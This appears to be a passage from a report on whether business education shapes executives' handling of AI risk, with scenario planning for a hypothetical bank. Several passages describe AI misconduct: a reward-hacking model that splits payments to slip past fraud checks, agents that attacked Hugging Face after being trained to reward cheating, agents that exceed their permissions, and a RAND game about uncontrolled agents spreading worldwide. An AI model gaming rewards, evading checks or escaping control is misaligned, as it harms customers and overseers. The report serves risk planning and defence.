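Studies of wages are a limited guide to how managers treat AI risk. Holding down pay moves money from workers to shareholders every year. An AI disaster would destroy wealth, including some of the shareholders' own, so even a manager who cares only about shareholders has some reason to prevent one. The studies are still relevant to how managers treat people outside the group they feel responsible for. If business education lowers *w* for a company's own staff, whom managers meet every day, it may well lower it for strangers too, though this is a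 guess because none of these studies measures AI risk.

### What the teaching might do

Acemoglu and colleagues name two ideas spread by business schools that might explain the results. One is that managers should maximise shareholder value, which the economist Milton Friedman argued in a 1970 magazine article and standard finance textbooks later adopted. The other is the lean corporation, the idea that finding and removing unnecessary costs is central to good management. In the 2022 version, the researchers acknowledge that they had no direct evidence on which ideas, if any, changed the managers' behaviour.

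In *Bad Management Theories Are Destroying Good Management Practices* (Ghoshal, 2005), the management scholar Sumantra Ghoshal argued that academic research on business had badly harmed the practice of management. He attributed the harm to a set of assumptions that had dominated management research and become part of how managers saw the world, and thought that managers rarely did damage by applying one particular theory.

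If Ghoshal is right, adding a class on AI ethics would change little. A student might spend two hours on the dangers of AI and forty hours in finance courses where every problem ends with calculating the value to shareholders. The finance courses would determine how the student thinks about those dangers, perhaps as costs to estimate and discount.

Critics accept parts of Ghoshal's argument more readily than the whole. Talking About Organizations (2021), a podcast on management research, asked whether it was fair or even complete. The podcast noted that Ghoshal died while preparing the article, which his colleagues and family finished, and that his recommendations have gaps that would need filling before they could change how managers learn. Defenders of economics reply that other disciplines have not offered an equally clear rival theory. The effect of these ideas is also hard to separate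 from the effect of pay, because boards began paying chief executives largely in shares in the same decades, which gave executives another reason to care about the share price.

The best evidence that a single course can matter comes from *ESG Education and Job Choice* (Yao, 2022), which studied leading MBA programmes that introduced compulsory courses on ethics, responsibility or sustainability in different years. ESG stands for environmental, social and governance, the categories investors use to score companies on such matters. Yao compared each graduate's employers before and after the degree, then compared those changes with the changes among earlier graduates of the same school and among graduates of the same year at schools without such a course.

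After schools introduced the courses, graduates took jobs at companies whose ESG scores were higher by about 8 percent of the median score. The change began with the first class that had to take the course. Graduates' pay growth from before the MBA to three years afterward also fell by 11 percentage points, from an average of about 125 percent. For someone who earned $80,000 before the degree, that is about $8,800 less a year.

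Yao also found that companies that hired these graduates did not improve their scores. Most of the graduates were too junior to change company policy, so the scores may still improve later. The graduates stayed longer at high-scoring companies and left low-scoring ones sooner.

A similar effect could make a compulsory course on AI risk backfire. Suppose a cautious developer and a careless one each hire 100 graduates a year, and the course makes 40 of the 200 reluctant to work for a careless developer. If all 40 join the cautious developer, the careless one fills its places with less worried people. The cautious developer gains staff who would support its safeguards, but the careless one, where objections are most needed, loses the people most likely to raise them.

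### What students hear about AI

Business schools have published warnings about catastrophic risks from AI. In September 2026 the Wharton School's online magazine ran *Tech Companies Can't Stop an AI Apocalypse Alone* (Walther, 2026), which argues that AI could threaten humanity and that society can't rely on a handful of technology companies to prevent it. Snyder and Mollick, who both work at Wharton, have each written scenarios in which AI improves very quickly or escapes control. MIT Sloan's article on the most urgent AI risks told businesses to watch for dangerous capabilities.

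An article in the school magazine is much weaker evidence of what students learn than a course requirement, because students don't have to read it. Walther is a visiting scholar who worked at the United Nations for more than 20 years, so the article is also weak evidence of what the school's permanent faculty teach in finance or strategy.

To find out what managers are taught about AI risk, researchers would have to read syllabi and assignments, not just count courses by title. Yao identified ethics courses by title words such as "responsibility" or "integrity", which works well for a subject that schools advertise. But a course called "AI and Responsibility" might cover only biased hiring software and customer privacy. Researchers could also miss a strategy course whose title doesn't mention risk but which spends a week on AI agents that exceed their permissions.

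The four-step scale for scenario sets would also work for courses. At the third step, students would work through a situation in which the danger occurs. At the top step, they would also have to choose a safeguard and justify its cost. Most students would remember a danger far better from either exercise than from a slide that only names it. Researchers should also count how courses cover bias, privacy and return on investment, to see whether loss of control, misuse and concentration of power receive less attention than other AI topics or whether AI as a whole receives little.

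Much of business education uses *teaching cases*, which put students in the position of a manager who has to make a decision. The choice of manager largely determines what the students learn. A case about the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face could begin on 27 June, with an employee on duty at OpenAI who has just received an alert and must decide whether to stop a test. Students would have to weigh a delay against a danger to strangers. If the case began on 21 July, with a communications director deciding how to announce the attack, students would learn about reputation instead, though the facts would be the same and either case could appear in a course on AI risk.

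Changing the core courses at a few schools would reach many future leaders. Harvard granted 19 percent of the business degrees held by the American chief executives in Acemoglu and colleagues' data, Wharton 8 percent and Stanford 5 percent. But a student who finishes an MBA at 29 may not run a large company until the 2040s or later, and many forecasters expect transformative AI before then. Short courses for current executives would have a much faster effect.

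### What executives fear and what they pay for

Surveys give some evidence of which risks executives notice. The executive search firm Egon Zehnder (2026) found that chief executives now name AI as their most critical challenge. The accounting and consulting firm KPMG (2026) surveyed 100 American chief executives in early 2026, and 60 percent said the pace of AI innovation and risk management would affect their company's prosperity over the next three years, more than chose any other factor.

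KPMG's larger survey, of 400 chief executives of big American companies, gives more detail about their fears. As Lichtenberg reports in *KPMG's CEO on why AI safety isn't another Y2K* (2026), cybercrime ranked first among the risks, and 85 percent said it would affect their company's prosperity within three years. Many blamed AI for the growing threat:

- 78 percent cited AI-powered deception of staff and targeted attacks.
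- 76 percent cited malicious software or fake emails made with AI.
- 73 percent cited risks to data and privacy from their own AI agents.

Executives therefore take misuse seriously when their own company is the target, whatever their education. That counts against the crude version of the hypothesis, that business school leaves managers blind to severe AI risks, but not against the more careful version, which is about whose losses they count. Apart from a general item on ethics, the concerns Lichtenberg reports are about harm to the company, so they don't include a fraudster using the company's products to rob strangers. A survey with a fixed list of answers also can't detect a fear that isn't on the list.

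Their spending only partly matches these worries. About 48 percent of the 400 chief executives were increasing investment in cybersecurity, a higher share than for any other risk. But 85 percent expected cybercrime to affect their company, so at least 37 percent expected it and were not increasing that investment. Some of them may already spend enough.

The gap is much wider for quantum computing. Powerful quantum computers could one day break the encryption that protects most company data. Sixty-two percent of the chief executives knew about the danger but did not treat it as a priority, and 4 percent had a plan. Yet 20 percent were increasing their spending to comply with US executive orders that require new encryption by 2030 or 2031. We would expect this if law influences spending more than awareness does. People also tend to put off dealing with distant dangers, so the gap may have little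 to do with what business schools teach.

Marketplace's *America's CEOs are spending big on AI, new KPMG survey finds* (2026) reports that nearly four in five chief executives will keep AI a top investment priority for the next three years. *Global leaders prioritize AI investment despite economic uncertainty* (2026), a KPMG survey of leaders in 20 countries, found that nearly three in four were concerned about data security, privacy and risk, their top concern about AI. Even so, 59 percent were already expanding their use of AI agents or running several together.

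Finance chiefs worry partly about what AI will cost. Deloitte asked North American finance chiefs about AI governance in the second quarter of 2026, and *North American CFOs express concerns about AI governance and risk management* (2026) lists their main concerns as uncertain costs, transparency and managing risks. Cohn (2026) adds in *CFOs spending heavily on AI* that many fear going over budget. Finance chiefs who worry first about the cost of AI are likely to scrutinize the cost of safeguards too.

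In a survey by EY (2026), senior American leaders said they would accept higher costs and slower launches to protect their data, govern autonomous systems and depend less on a single supplier. The last two goals are company-level versions of concerns about loss of control and market concentration, so the survey is good evidence that executives consider more than cost. However, all three measures protect the company that pays for them, and it is easier to accept a cost in a survey than to approve it in a budget.

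In an IBM survey of 1,667 senior executives in charge of AI, 75 percent said that governance, risk or compliance had delayed action based on AI, according to EconoTimes' *IBM Survey Finds Few AI Executives Control Investment Decisions* (2026). Some of those delays probably prevented harm, but the answers don't show whether the executives saw them as protection or as an obstacle. IBM collected the answers between April and June, before the attack on Hugging Face.

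Executives may also rely on AI too readily. *Executives are more likely to trust AI over themselves* (Peck, 2026) reports a survey in which executives were twice as likely as ordinary workers to trust AI over their own judgement. Executives who trust AI that much have less reason to pay someone to check it. Their training could have caused this trust, but so could their job, since they spend their days acting on other people's work. Many also see fewer of AI's everyday mistakes than the staff who correct them.

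Pay and job security probably matter too. *AI-driven job insecurity hits the C-suite amid scaling concerns* (Tilo, 2026) reports that executives fear for their jobs as boards judge them on how widely they expand the use of AI. BCG's survey of chief executives found much the same. Whether or not they have an MBA, these executives have a strong personal reason to launch an agent before its controls are ready.

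*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the researchers in a new survey wanted to slow or stop the development of frontier AI. A chief executive can buy today's AI and still want developers to slow down, so the chief executives' spending plans don't necessarily conflict with this result. Researchers and executives also differ in their knowledge, employers and incentives, so any disagreement between them can't be attributed to education alone.

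Many of the surveys come from companies that sell protection against these risks. Tim Walsh, who leads KPMG in the United States, told Lichtenberg that replacing old and insecure systems was a multibillion-dollar business opportunity for the firm. Asked about seemingly conflicting answers on hiring and job cuts, he advised readers to "discount the percentages" and trust only their direction. That advice also makes sense for the figures on risk.

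### What annual reports add

Listed companies in the United States must describe in their annual reports the risks that would matter to an investor. Counting the AI risks in these reports would be a poor way to measure what executives worry about. Lawyers write much of the risk section to protect the company from lawsuits, as they did in Anthropic's prospectus, and companies in the same industry often use similar wording. The requirement also leaves out many harms to people other than investors. A retailer might mention hijacked AI agents because customers could sue. It would have no legal reason to mention that its agents were helping one supplier gain power over a whole country, unless this threatened the retailer's profits.

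Comparing a company's reports before and after a change of chief executive is more informative, because the lawyers and the industry mostly stay the same. Acemoglu and colleagues did this with American annual reports and found that chief executives with business degrees emphasized shareholder value and leanness more than their predecessors without them. Researchers could use the same method to compare how much each chief executive's reports cover harm that the company's AI might do to people outside the company.

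The emphasis on leanness may matter more for AI than the emphasis on shareholders. The people who check an AI agent's work rarely produce anything, and in a good month they find no errors, so a manager used to removing unnecessary costs could easily see them as one. Deloitte's advice to leave staff enough slack to deal with the unexpected conflicts with that habit. If an agent pays 5,000 invoices a month, a checker paid $6,000 a month might catch one false $40,000 payment a year. The checker would then cost $72,000 a year to save $40,000, and a lean company would cut the job. But this calculation leaves out the rare month in which a hijacker takes control of the agent, when the checker might save the company millions.

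### How far the evidence supports the idea

There is good evidence that the person in charge changes how a company behaves, and that business graduates share less of its gains with workers. There is moderate evidence that education causes part of this difference, since findings from both the Danish schools and the MBA programmes suggest it isn't due entirely to who studies business. The research provides no direct evidence that education changes how executives treat AI risk.

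The hypothesis is weakest for the companies that build frontier systems. Sam Altman of OpenAI dropped out of a computer science degree, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic has a doctorate in physics. Neither went to business school. Yet OpenAI let a test continue after an alert, and Anthropic narrowed the conditions under which it would delay a dangerous model. Competition is a simpler explanation for those decisions than either man's education.

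Business education could still influence developers through their investors, directors and senior staff, many of whom do have business degrees. The 2022 version of *Eclipse of Rent-Sharing* suggests that management consultants helped to spread ideas from business schools to managers in general. If so, comparing managers with and without business degrees understates the effect, because both groups have absorbed the same ideas. This is plausible, but it makes the hypothesis harder to refute. If business graduates treated AI risk no differently from everyone else, a supporter could still argue that business schools had influenced both groups.

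The hypothesis is more convincing for consultancies and for companies that buy AI. Their scenarios describe attacks, unreliable systems and dominant suppliers at length when these threaten the reader's company, but give much less space to harm to anyone else. Business education that taught people to count only the firm's losses would produce this pattern, but clients who pay for advice about their own companies would produce it too. The available evidence can't distinguish between these explanations.

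### A study that would test it

Executive programmes offer the best place for an experiment, because the participants already control budgets. A school that teaches the same AI course to many groups each year could assign the groups at random to one of three versions:

- The ordinary course, on strategy and return on investment.
- The same course with a session on how AI could harm the participants' own companies.
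- The same course with a session of equal length on how AI could harm people outside those companies.

The second version would show whether managers only need to hear about severe risks. Comparing it with the third would show whether teaching can also change whose losses they consider. Random assignment would address selection bias, since the same kinds of people would take all three versions.

The researchers would measure noticing, responsibility and spending separately. To measure noticing, they would describe a company that plans to launch an AI agent and ask participants to list, without prompts, what could go wrong. If 20 percent of managers listed a serious harm to outsiders after the ordinary course and 30 percent did after the new one, the researchers would need about 290 managers in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. They would probably need more,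 because managers in the same class are likely to influence one another's answers.

Researchers could measure responsibility with a decision like the developer's $20 million test, varying the share of the $100 billion loss that the company would bear and recording the lowest share at which each manager approved the test. A manager who counts only the company's losses should approve it once the company bears more than 20 percent. One who approves it at 10 percent is acting as if *w* were at least 0.11, and one who approves it at 5 percent as if *w* were at least 0.16.

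The same exercise could compare education with other influences on managers' decisions. Some managers would read that their bonus depends on the launch date, some that a new law makes the company pay for more of the harm, and some that every competitor must wait too. If the course changed few decisions and the law changed many, reformers should spend their effort on the law.

Classroom answers are a weak test of spending, because participants can usually guess what the teacher hopes to hear. The researchers would have to return a year or two later and check what the participants' companies had done, such as whether they had capped what an AI agent could pay out or hired anyone to watch for customers misusing their products. They would also need to record who had changed jobs. If the managers most worried about AI had left the companies that took the most risks, as Yao's graduates left companies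 with poor scores, the average participant would look more careful even though the riskiest companies had become less careful.

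## How a company can plan for the missing risks

A company can widen its scenarios now. A hypothetical British bank, for example, has 1.5 million customers. Its AI agents answer most customers' questions and release about 100,000 payments a day, and all of them run on one supplier's frontier model. The bank still keeps the older, rule-based payment system that the agents replaced, and 40 employees who know how to run it, at a cost of £3 million a year. The directors have to decide whether to close that system next year.

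### The usual four scenarios

The strategy team begins with a two-by-two matrix whose axes are its critical uncertainties: the pace of AI progress and customers' willingness to deal with AI agents.

| | Customers accept agents | Customers want people |
|---|---|---|
| **AI improves fast** | "Silent bank": agents do nearly everything, branches close | "Paid attention": rivals charge extra for a human adviser |
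| **AI improves slowly** | "Steady saving": agents do routine work, costs fall a little each year | "Call me back": long queues, and the bank rehires staff |

The workshop is worth the time. The directors learn that some customers might pay for a human adviser, and they get a signpost to watch, the share of callers who ask for a person. They also identify no-regret moves, such as tidying up customer records and retraining call-centre staff.

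All four scenarios assume that the agents follow their instructions and the model is available every day. Under those assumptions, closing the old payment system looks like another no-regret move. It saves £3 million a year in every scenario, because customers who dislike agents want a person to talk to but don't care what releases their rent payment.

### Finding what the bank takes for granted

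In *A Faster Way to Build Scenarios That Yield Strategic Insight*, Ramirez, Lang and colleagues describe a method from Oxford's business school that starts with finding such assumptions. They call the future that a company's current strategy takes for granted a *ghost scenario*. The planning team lists the assumptions behind it, picks the few that matter most to the decision-makers, and writes futures that contradict them.

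Fazer, a Finnish food company, drew up 15 assumptions from interviews with senior managers. Twenty senior staff worked on eight of them in a two-day workshop, and the company had about six scenarios within two months of starting. Fazer had treated climate change mainly as a matter of cutting emissions, but one scenario made its managers consider what would happen if countermeasures failed and the crops the company depends on suffered.

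Unum Limited, a British insurer that sells employee benefits, held a one-day workshop where groups received cards with opposing claims, for example that AI creates skilled jobs or that it widely displaces workers. Each group had to work out a chain of events that could lead to a given set of outcomes by 2040.

Both companies used language models for research and drafting the stories. Ramirez and colleagues estimate that this cut the time spent producing stories and videos by half at Fazer and by 40 percent at Unum. Two of these researchers work at those companies, and the team does not compare the resulting decisions with those from a slower process.

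The method can challenge only the assumptions that somebody mentions. Unum's team drew on strategy documents, board minutes, and a survey of executives, and produced scenarios about jobs and government intervention, which suit a company that insures employees. Few executives would think to list the assumption that the bank's model will keep working, so the bank's team should also ask the people who run payments what could stop payments tomorrow. Suppose these interviews reveal three assumptions: the model will always be available, the agents will keep to their permissions, and trouble with another bank's agents will stay at that bank.

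### From two uncertainties to five

The team can now put these assumptions into a table with its original two uncertainties.

| Uncertainty | One extreme | The other extreme |
|---|---|---|
| AI progress | Slow | Fast |
| Customers | Accept agents | Want people |
| Other banks | Use many different models | Mostly use the same model as this bank |
| Agents' conduct | Keep to their permissions | Misbehave at many firms at once |
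| Access to the model | Uninterrupted | Suddenly lost |

The old payment system isn't in the table because the bank controls it.

Five uncertainties with two extremes each give 32 combinations. Like the UK Government Office for Science, the team discards those that make no sense. Agents at many firms are very unlikely to go wrong together if the firms use different models, and customers would stop accepting agents after such a failure. Removing every combination with either contradiction leaves 20.

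Eight of the 20 combinations are versions of the original four scenarios, because the agents behave and the model stays available. In the other 12, the agents misbehave, the model disappears, or both. The combinations are not equally likely, so the chance of trouble isn't necessarily 12 in 20. The matrix left out all 12 of these combinations, and the team writes up two of them.

### Many agents, one mistake

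In "Same mistake", the supplier releases a faster version of its model in March, and most large banks install it within a month. During training, the model earned rewards for completing payments. It learned that a payment held for a fraud check often goes through if an agent splits it into smaller ones. Each bank notices fewer stuck payments and counts this as an improvement. In June a criminal gang realises that the checks no longer stop large transfers and empties accounts at eleven banks over a weekend. On Monday, three days before payday, all eleven switch off their agents and start looking for temporary payments staff.

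The shared model makes a joint failure far more likely. Suppose 20 banks each have a 2 percent chance per year of a serious failure by their agents. If the failures are independent, the chance that five or more banks fail in the same year is about one in 26,000. If every failure comes from a fault in the shared model, all 20 fail together, and the chance is one in 50. Each bank's own risk is 2 percent in both cases, so a bank that looks only at its own figures would not see the difference until it asked another bank for help and found that it had failed too.

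The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July are a partial precedent. Nearly all of them ran on one model whose training had rewarded complex cheating. But they all belonged to one company and exchanged messages, whereas agents at separate banks would share only their training.

The signposts below are questions about events up to the end of 2027. The probabilities are invented, and a real bank would collect estimates from its staff or from outside forecasters.

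| By the end of 2027, will... | Chance | Decision if it happens |
|---|---|---|
| more than half of the ten largest British banks release payments with the same model? | 40% | Have another supplier's model check every payment above £10,000 |
| the supplier confirm that one fault affected agents at three or more customers? | 25% | Halve the agents' payment limits that day, until the supplier explains the fault |
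| the bank's agents break a rule in more than 1 percent of the impossible tasks in its monthly test? | 15% | Let agents prepare payments but not release them |

The probabilities help the bank decide how much to prepare in advance. Signing up another supplier takes months, so with a 40 percent chance of needing one, the bank should start negotiating now. Halving the payment limits takes minutes, so the bank needs only a written instruction that names who may order it. The monthly test uses impossible tasks because the agents in July misbehaved mostly on tasks they could not complete.

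*Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026) recommends that smaller companies using AI at least name an executive responsible for it, list every use, rank those uses by risk, and give people a way to override the system where the consequences are serious. The list matters most here because a bank might discover from it that the fraud-detection software it bought from another company runs on the same model as its AI agents, so the check would fail along with the agents. This can easily happen without anyone at the bank choosing it. Anthropic, for instance, has an agreement with DXC, a large IT services company, to build Claude into the systems that banks and airlines rely on.

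The bank also has duties to people outside it. Suppose its staff notice the split payments in April. Fixing the problem quietly would protect the bank's own customers and spare it embarrassment, but it would leave ten other banks exposed. The bank should tell the supplier, the regulator and the other banks within a day, even if the law allows more time. It should also refund customers who lost money without making them prove that an agent was at fault, because they have no access to the records.

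Cibralic and colleagues suggest that large buyers put safety requirements into their purchasing. The bank could ask the supplier to:

- tell all its customers within 24 hours when it finds a serious fault at any of them
- let customers keep the previous version for three months after an update
- give independent investigators its records after an incident.

One bank is too small a customer to insist on many of these terms, but twenty banks asking for the same ones would be harder to refuse. The terms would also protect smaller firms that have no bargaining power.

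### A model that disappears overnight

In "Locked out", the supplier switches off the bank's model on a Friday evening and cannot say when it will return. Something close to this happened in June 2026.

At 5.21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a US government order to suspend access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to disable both models for all its customers to be sure of complying. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes the order as the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

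The letter did not explain the government's concern in any detail. AP's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) reports that, by Anthropic's account, the concern began when Amazon cybersecurity researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method had turned up only minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. It said that holding the whole industry to this standard would essentially stop developers from releasing new models.

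Two weeks later the government allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. O'Brien (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that on the same day OpenAI restricted its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to customers the administration had approved. OpenAI did so at the government's request and said this kind of process should not become permanent.

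The dispute ended on 30 June, 18 days after the order, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says Trump administration lifted restrictions*. Fable 5 then became widely available, but Mythos 5 returned only to selected organisations based in the United States. A British bank that had built its agents on Mythos 5 would still have had no access to it.

DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* that even parts of the US National Security Agency lost access to the model that month.

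These events show that access can end within hours, for reasons unrelated to the customer. They are weaker evidence that a bank would lose a model it depends on. Anthropic had launched both models only days earlier, so hardly any bank would have trusted them with payments, and its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available. OpenAI's customers lost no access they already had. An order would stop the bank's payments only if it covered a model that had been on sale for months.

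The cheapest protection against a repeat of June is therefore the supplier's previous model, if the bank regularly tests its agents on it. That would not help if the supplier went bankrupt, suffered a cyberattack or had a dispute with its government. Customer service could then move to another supplier, especially if the bank had reserved capacity there before other banks needed it too. Payments are harder to move because the bank would want months of testing before it trusted a new model with money, so the old payment system matters most when all the supplier's models are unavailable.

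Suppose losing them for 18 days would cost the bank £4 million a day without the old system and £0.5 million a day with it. The old system would save £63 million, so keeping it at £3 million a year is worthwhile if the chance of such a loss is above about 5 percent a year. The June events don't show that the chance is that high.

But customers would lose money too, through late wages, missed rent and penalty charges. If the old system also spared them £5 million a day in losses that the bank would not refund, it would save £153 million in all, and keeping it would be worthwhile at a probability of about 2 percent. Directors who count their customers' losses would therefore keep the system at a lower probability than directors who don't.

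These signposts would help the directors revise their estimate. The chances are again invented.

| By the end of 2027, will... | Chance | Decision if it happens |
|---|---|---|
| outside researchers publish a way round the safeguards of the bank's model? | 50% | Run customer service on the second supplier's model for a day |
| a government order a developer to withdraw any model already on sale? | 30% | Run a full day's payments on the old system within a week |
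| a government order the withdrawal of a model that has been on sale for more than six months? | 8% | Rule out closing the old system, and move half the customer service agents to the second supplier for good |

The last signpost is the least likely to appear but would be the most informative, because it would remove the main reason to think that the events of June could not happen to a bank. For the same reason, the directors should not wait for it before deciding about the old system. If they close the system and the 40 employees leave, the bank cannot rebuild it in a week.

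If the model becomes unavailable, the bank should publish the order in which it will process payments, with wages, benefits and rent ahead of payments that can wait, and provide a telephone line for customers who can't use its app. It should not move payments overnight to a model it has never tested, because that would keep the bank running by putting its customers at risk.

The government may also have been right to withdraw the model, so the plan can't depend on lobbying to get it back. The bank can reasonably lobby for vetting before release, because rejecting a model before the bank adopts it is much less disruptive than withdrawing one that already releases the bank's payments. In June, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary process for the government to examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before their release. BCG notes that Demis Hassabis,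 the head of Google DeepMind, has since proposed a standards body with the power to approve new models.

### Rehearsing the plan

A game may expose steps in a written plan that nobody can carry out. In the Infinite Potential series, RAND puts people in the middle of an imagined AI crisis and records what they find they need. Girven, a member of the team, says it had run 52 games on nine scenarios by October 2025 and describes the goal as preparedness rather than prediction. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the number of games in the hundreds.

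A game takes two hours, has 10 to 16 players and requires no preparation from them. In many games the players act as senior US officials advising the president, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser. An expert briefs them on a crisis 12 to 18 months in the future, and they discuss what to do. The game has two turns, and in the second the situation changes, usually for the worse. Afterwards the players reconsider their first decisions, and some groups work backwards to what could have prevented the crisis. Notetakers record the judgements the players had to make, the abilities they lacked and the plans they wished had existed.

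Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe four runs of a game called "Robot Insurgency", which resembles the bank's "Same mistake" on a much larger scale. The game starts with a cyberattack that kills 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried it out and are spreading through networks worldwide.

The players' choices depended on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they wanted to prepare for a confrontation over Taiwan, but if the agents were, they needed China's help to lock down networks. They therefore looked for steps that made sense in either case, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attackers might have reached. They also wanted to shut down the most dangerous machines without shutting down all of them, but doubted that the government could do this.

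The bank could run a version of this exercise for its own directors. In the first turn, customers report missing money on a Monday morning and nobody knows why. The bank needs its agents to watch for suspicious transfers if a gang is using stolen passwords, but it has to switch them off if they are splitting payments. The directors would need steps that help in both cases, such as cutting payment limits, preserving the records and calling in the staff who run the old system. In the second turn, the supplier reveals that ten other banks have the same fault. The directors might discover that they can't stop the payment agents without cutting off customer service, a problem the bank could fix before a real crisis.

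Sytsma and other RAND researchers reported in November 2026 on 26 games that covered economic disruption. They ran the games between April 2025 and May 2026 with players from government, business and civil society. Players in nearly every game warned that AGI could displace whole categories of workers very quickly and overwhelm existing safety nets. The researchers conclude that the disruption could outpace every tool the government now has.

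This finding points to a risk missing from the bank's table. The strategy team considered AI's effect on the bank's staff, but mass unemployment would also leave many customers unable to repay their loans. The table needs a sixth row for customers' incomes, and the bank should not assume that public support would keep those incomes up.

The games are weak evidence about how a real crisis would go. RAND's researchers chose the crisis and the options that staff gave the players. Players who recommend a drastic shutdown don't face its consequences. In the four "Robot Insurgency" runs, 33 of the 50 players were analysts from RAND and other research organisations, and the rest were current or former government officials, so the results are a poor guide to how a bank's directors would behave.

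The reports also record what players thought they needed, but don't test whether playing helped anyone handle a real emergency. In *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025) draw lessons from almost 200 hours of a different AI strategy game, but they had not yet published an evaluation of the game's impact either.

Fazer found that managers easily put scenarios aside unless the company builds them into its regular strategy reviews. The bank could attach both of its new scenarios to the yearly budget decision on the old payment system, so that the directors would have to read them before closing the system.

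The bank can also test part of the plan without role-play. On a quiet Sunday, it could switch off its payment agents, run the old system for a day and count how many payments arrive late. If 40 employees can't keep up on a Sunday, the £63 million saving isn't real, and the bank needs a better fallback.
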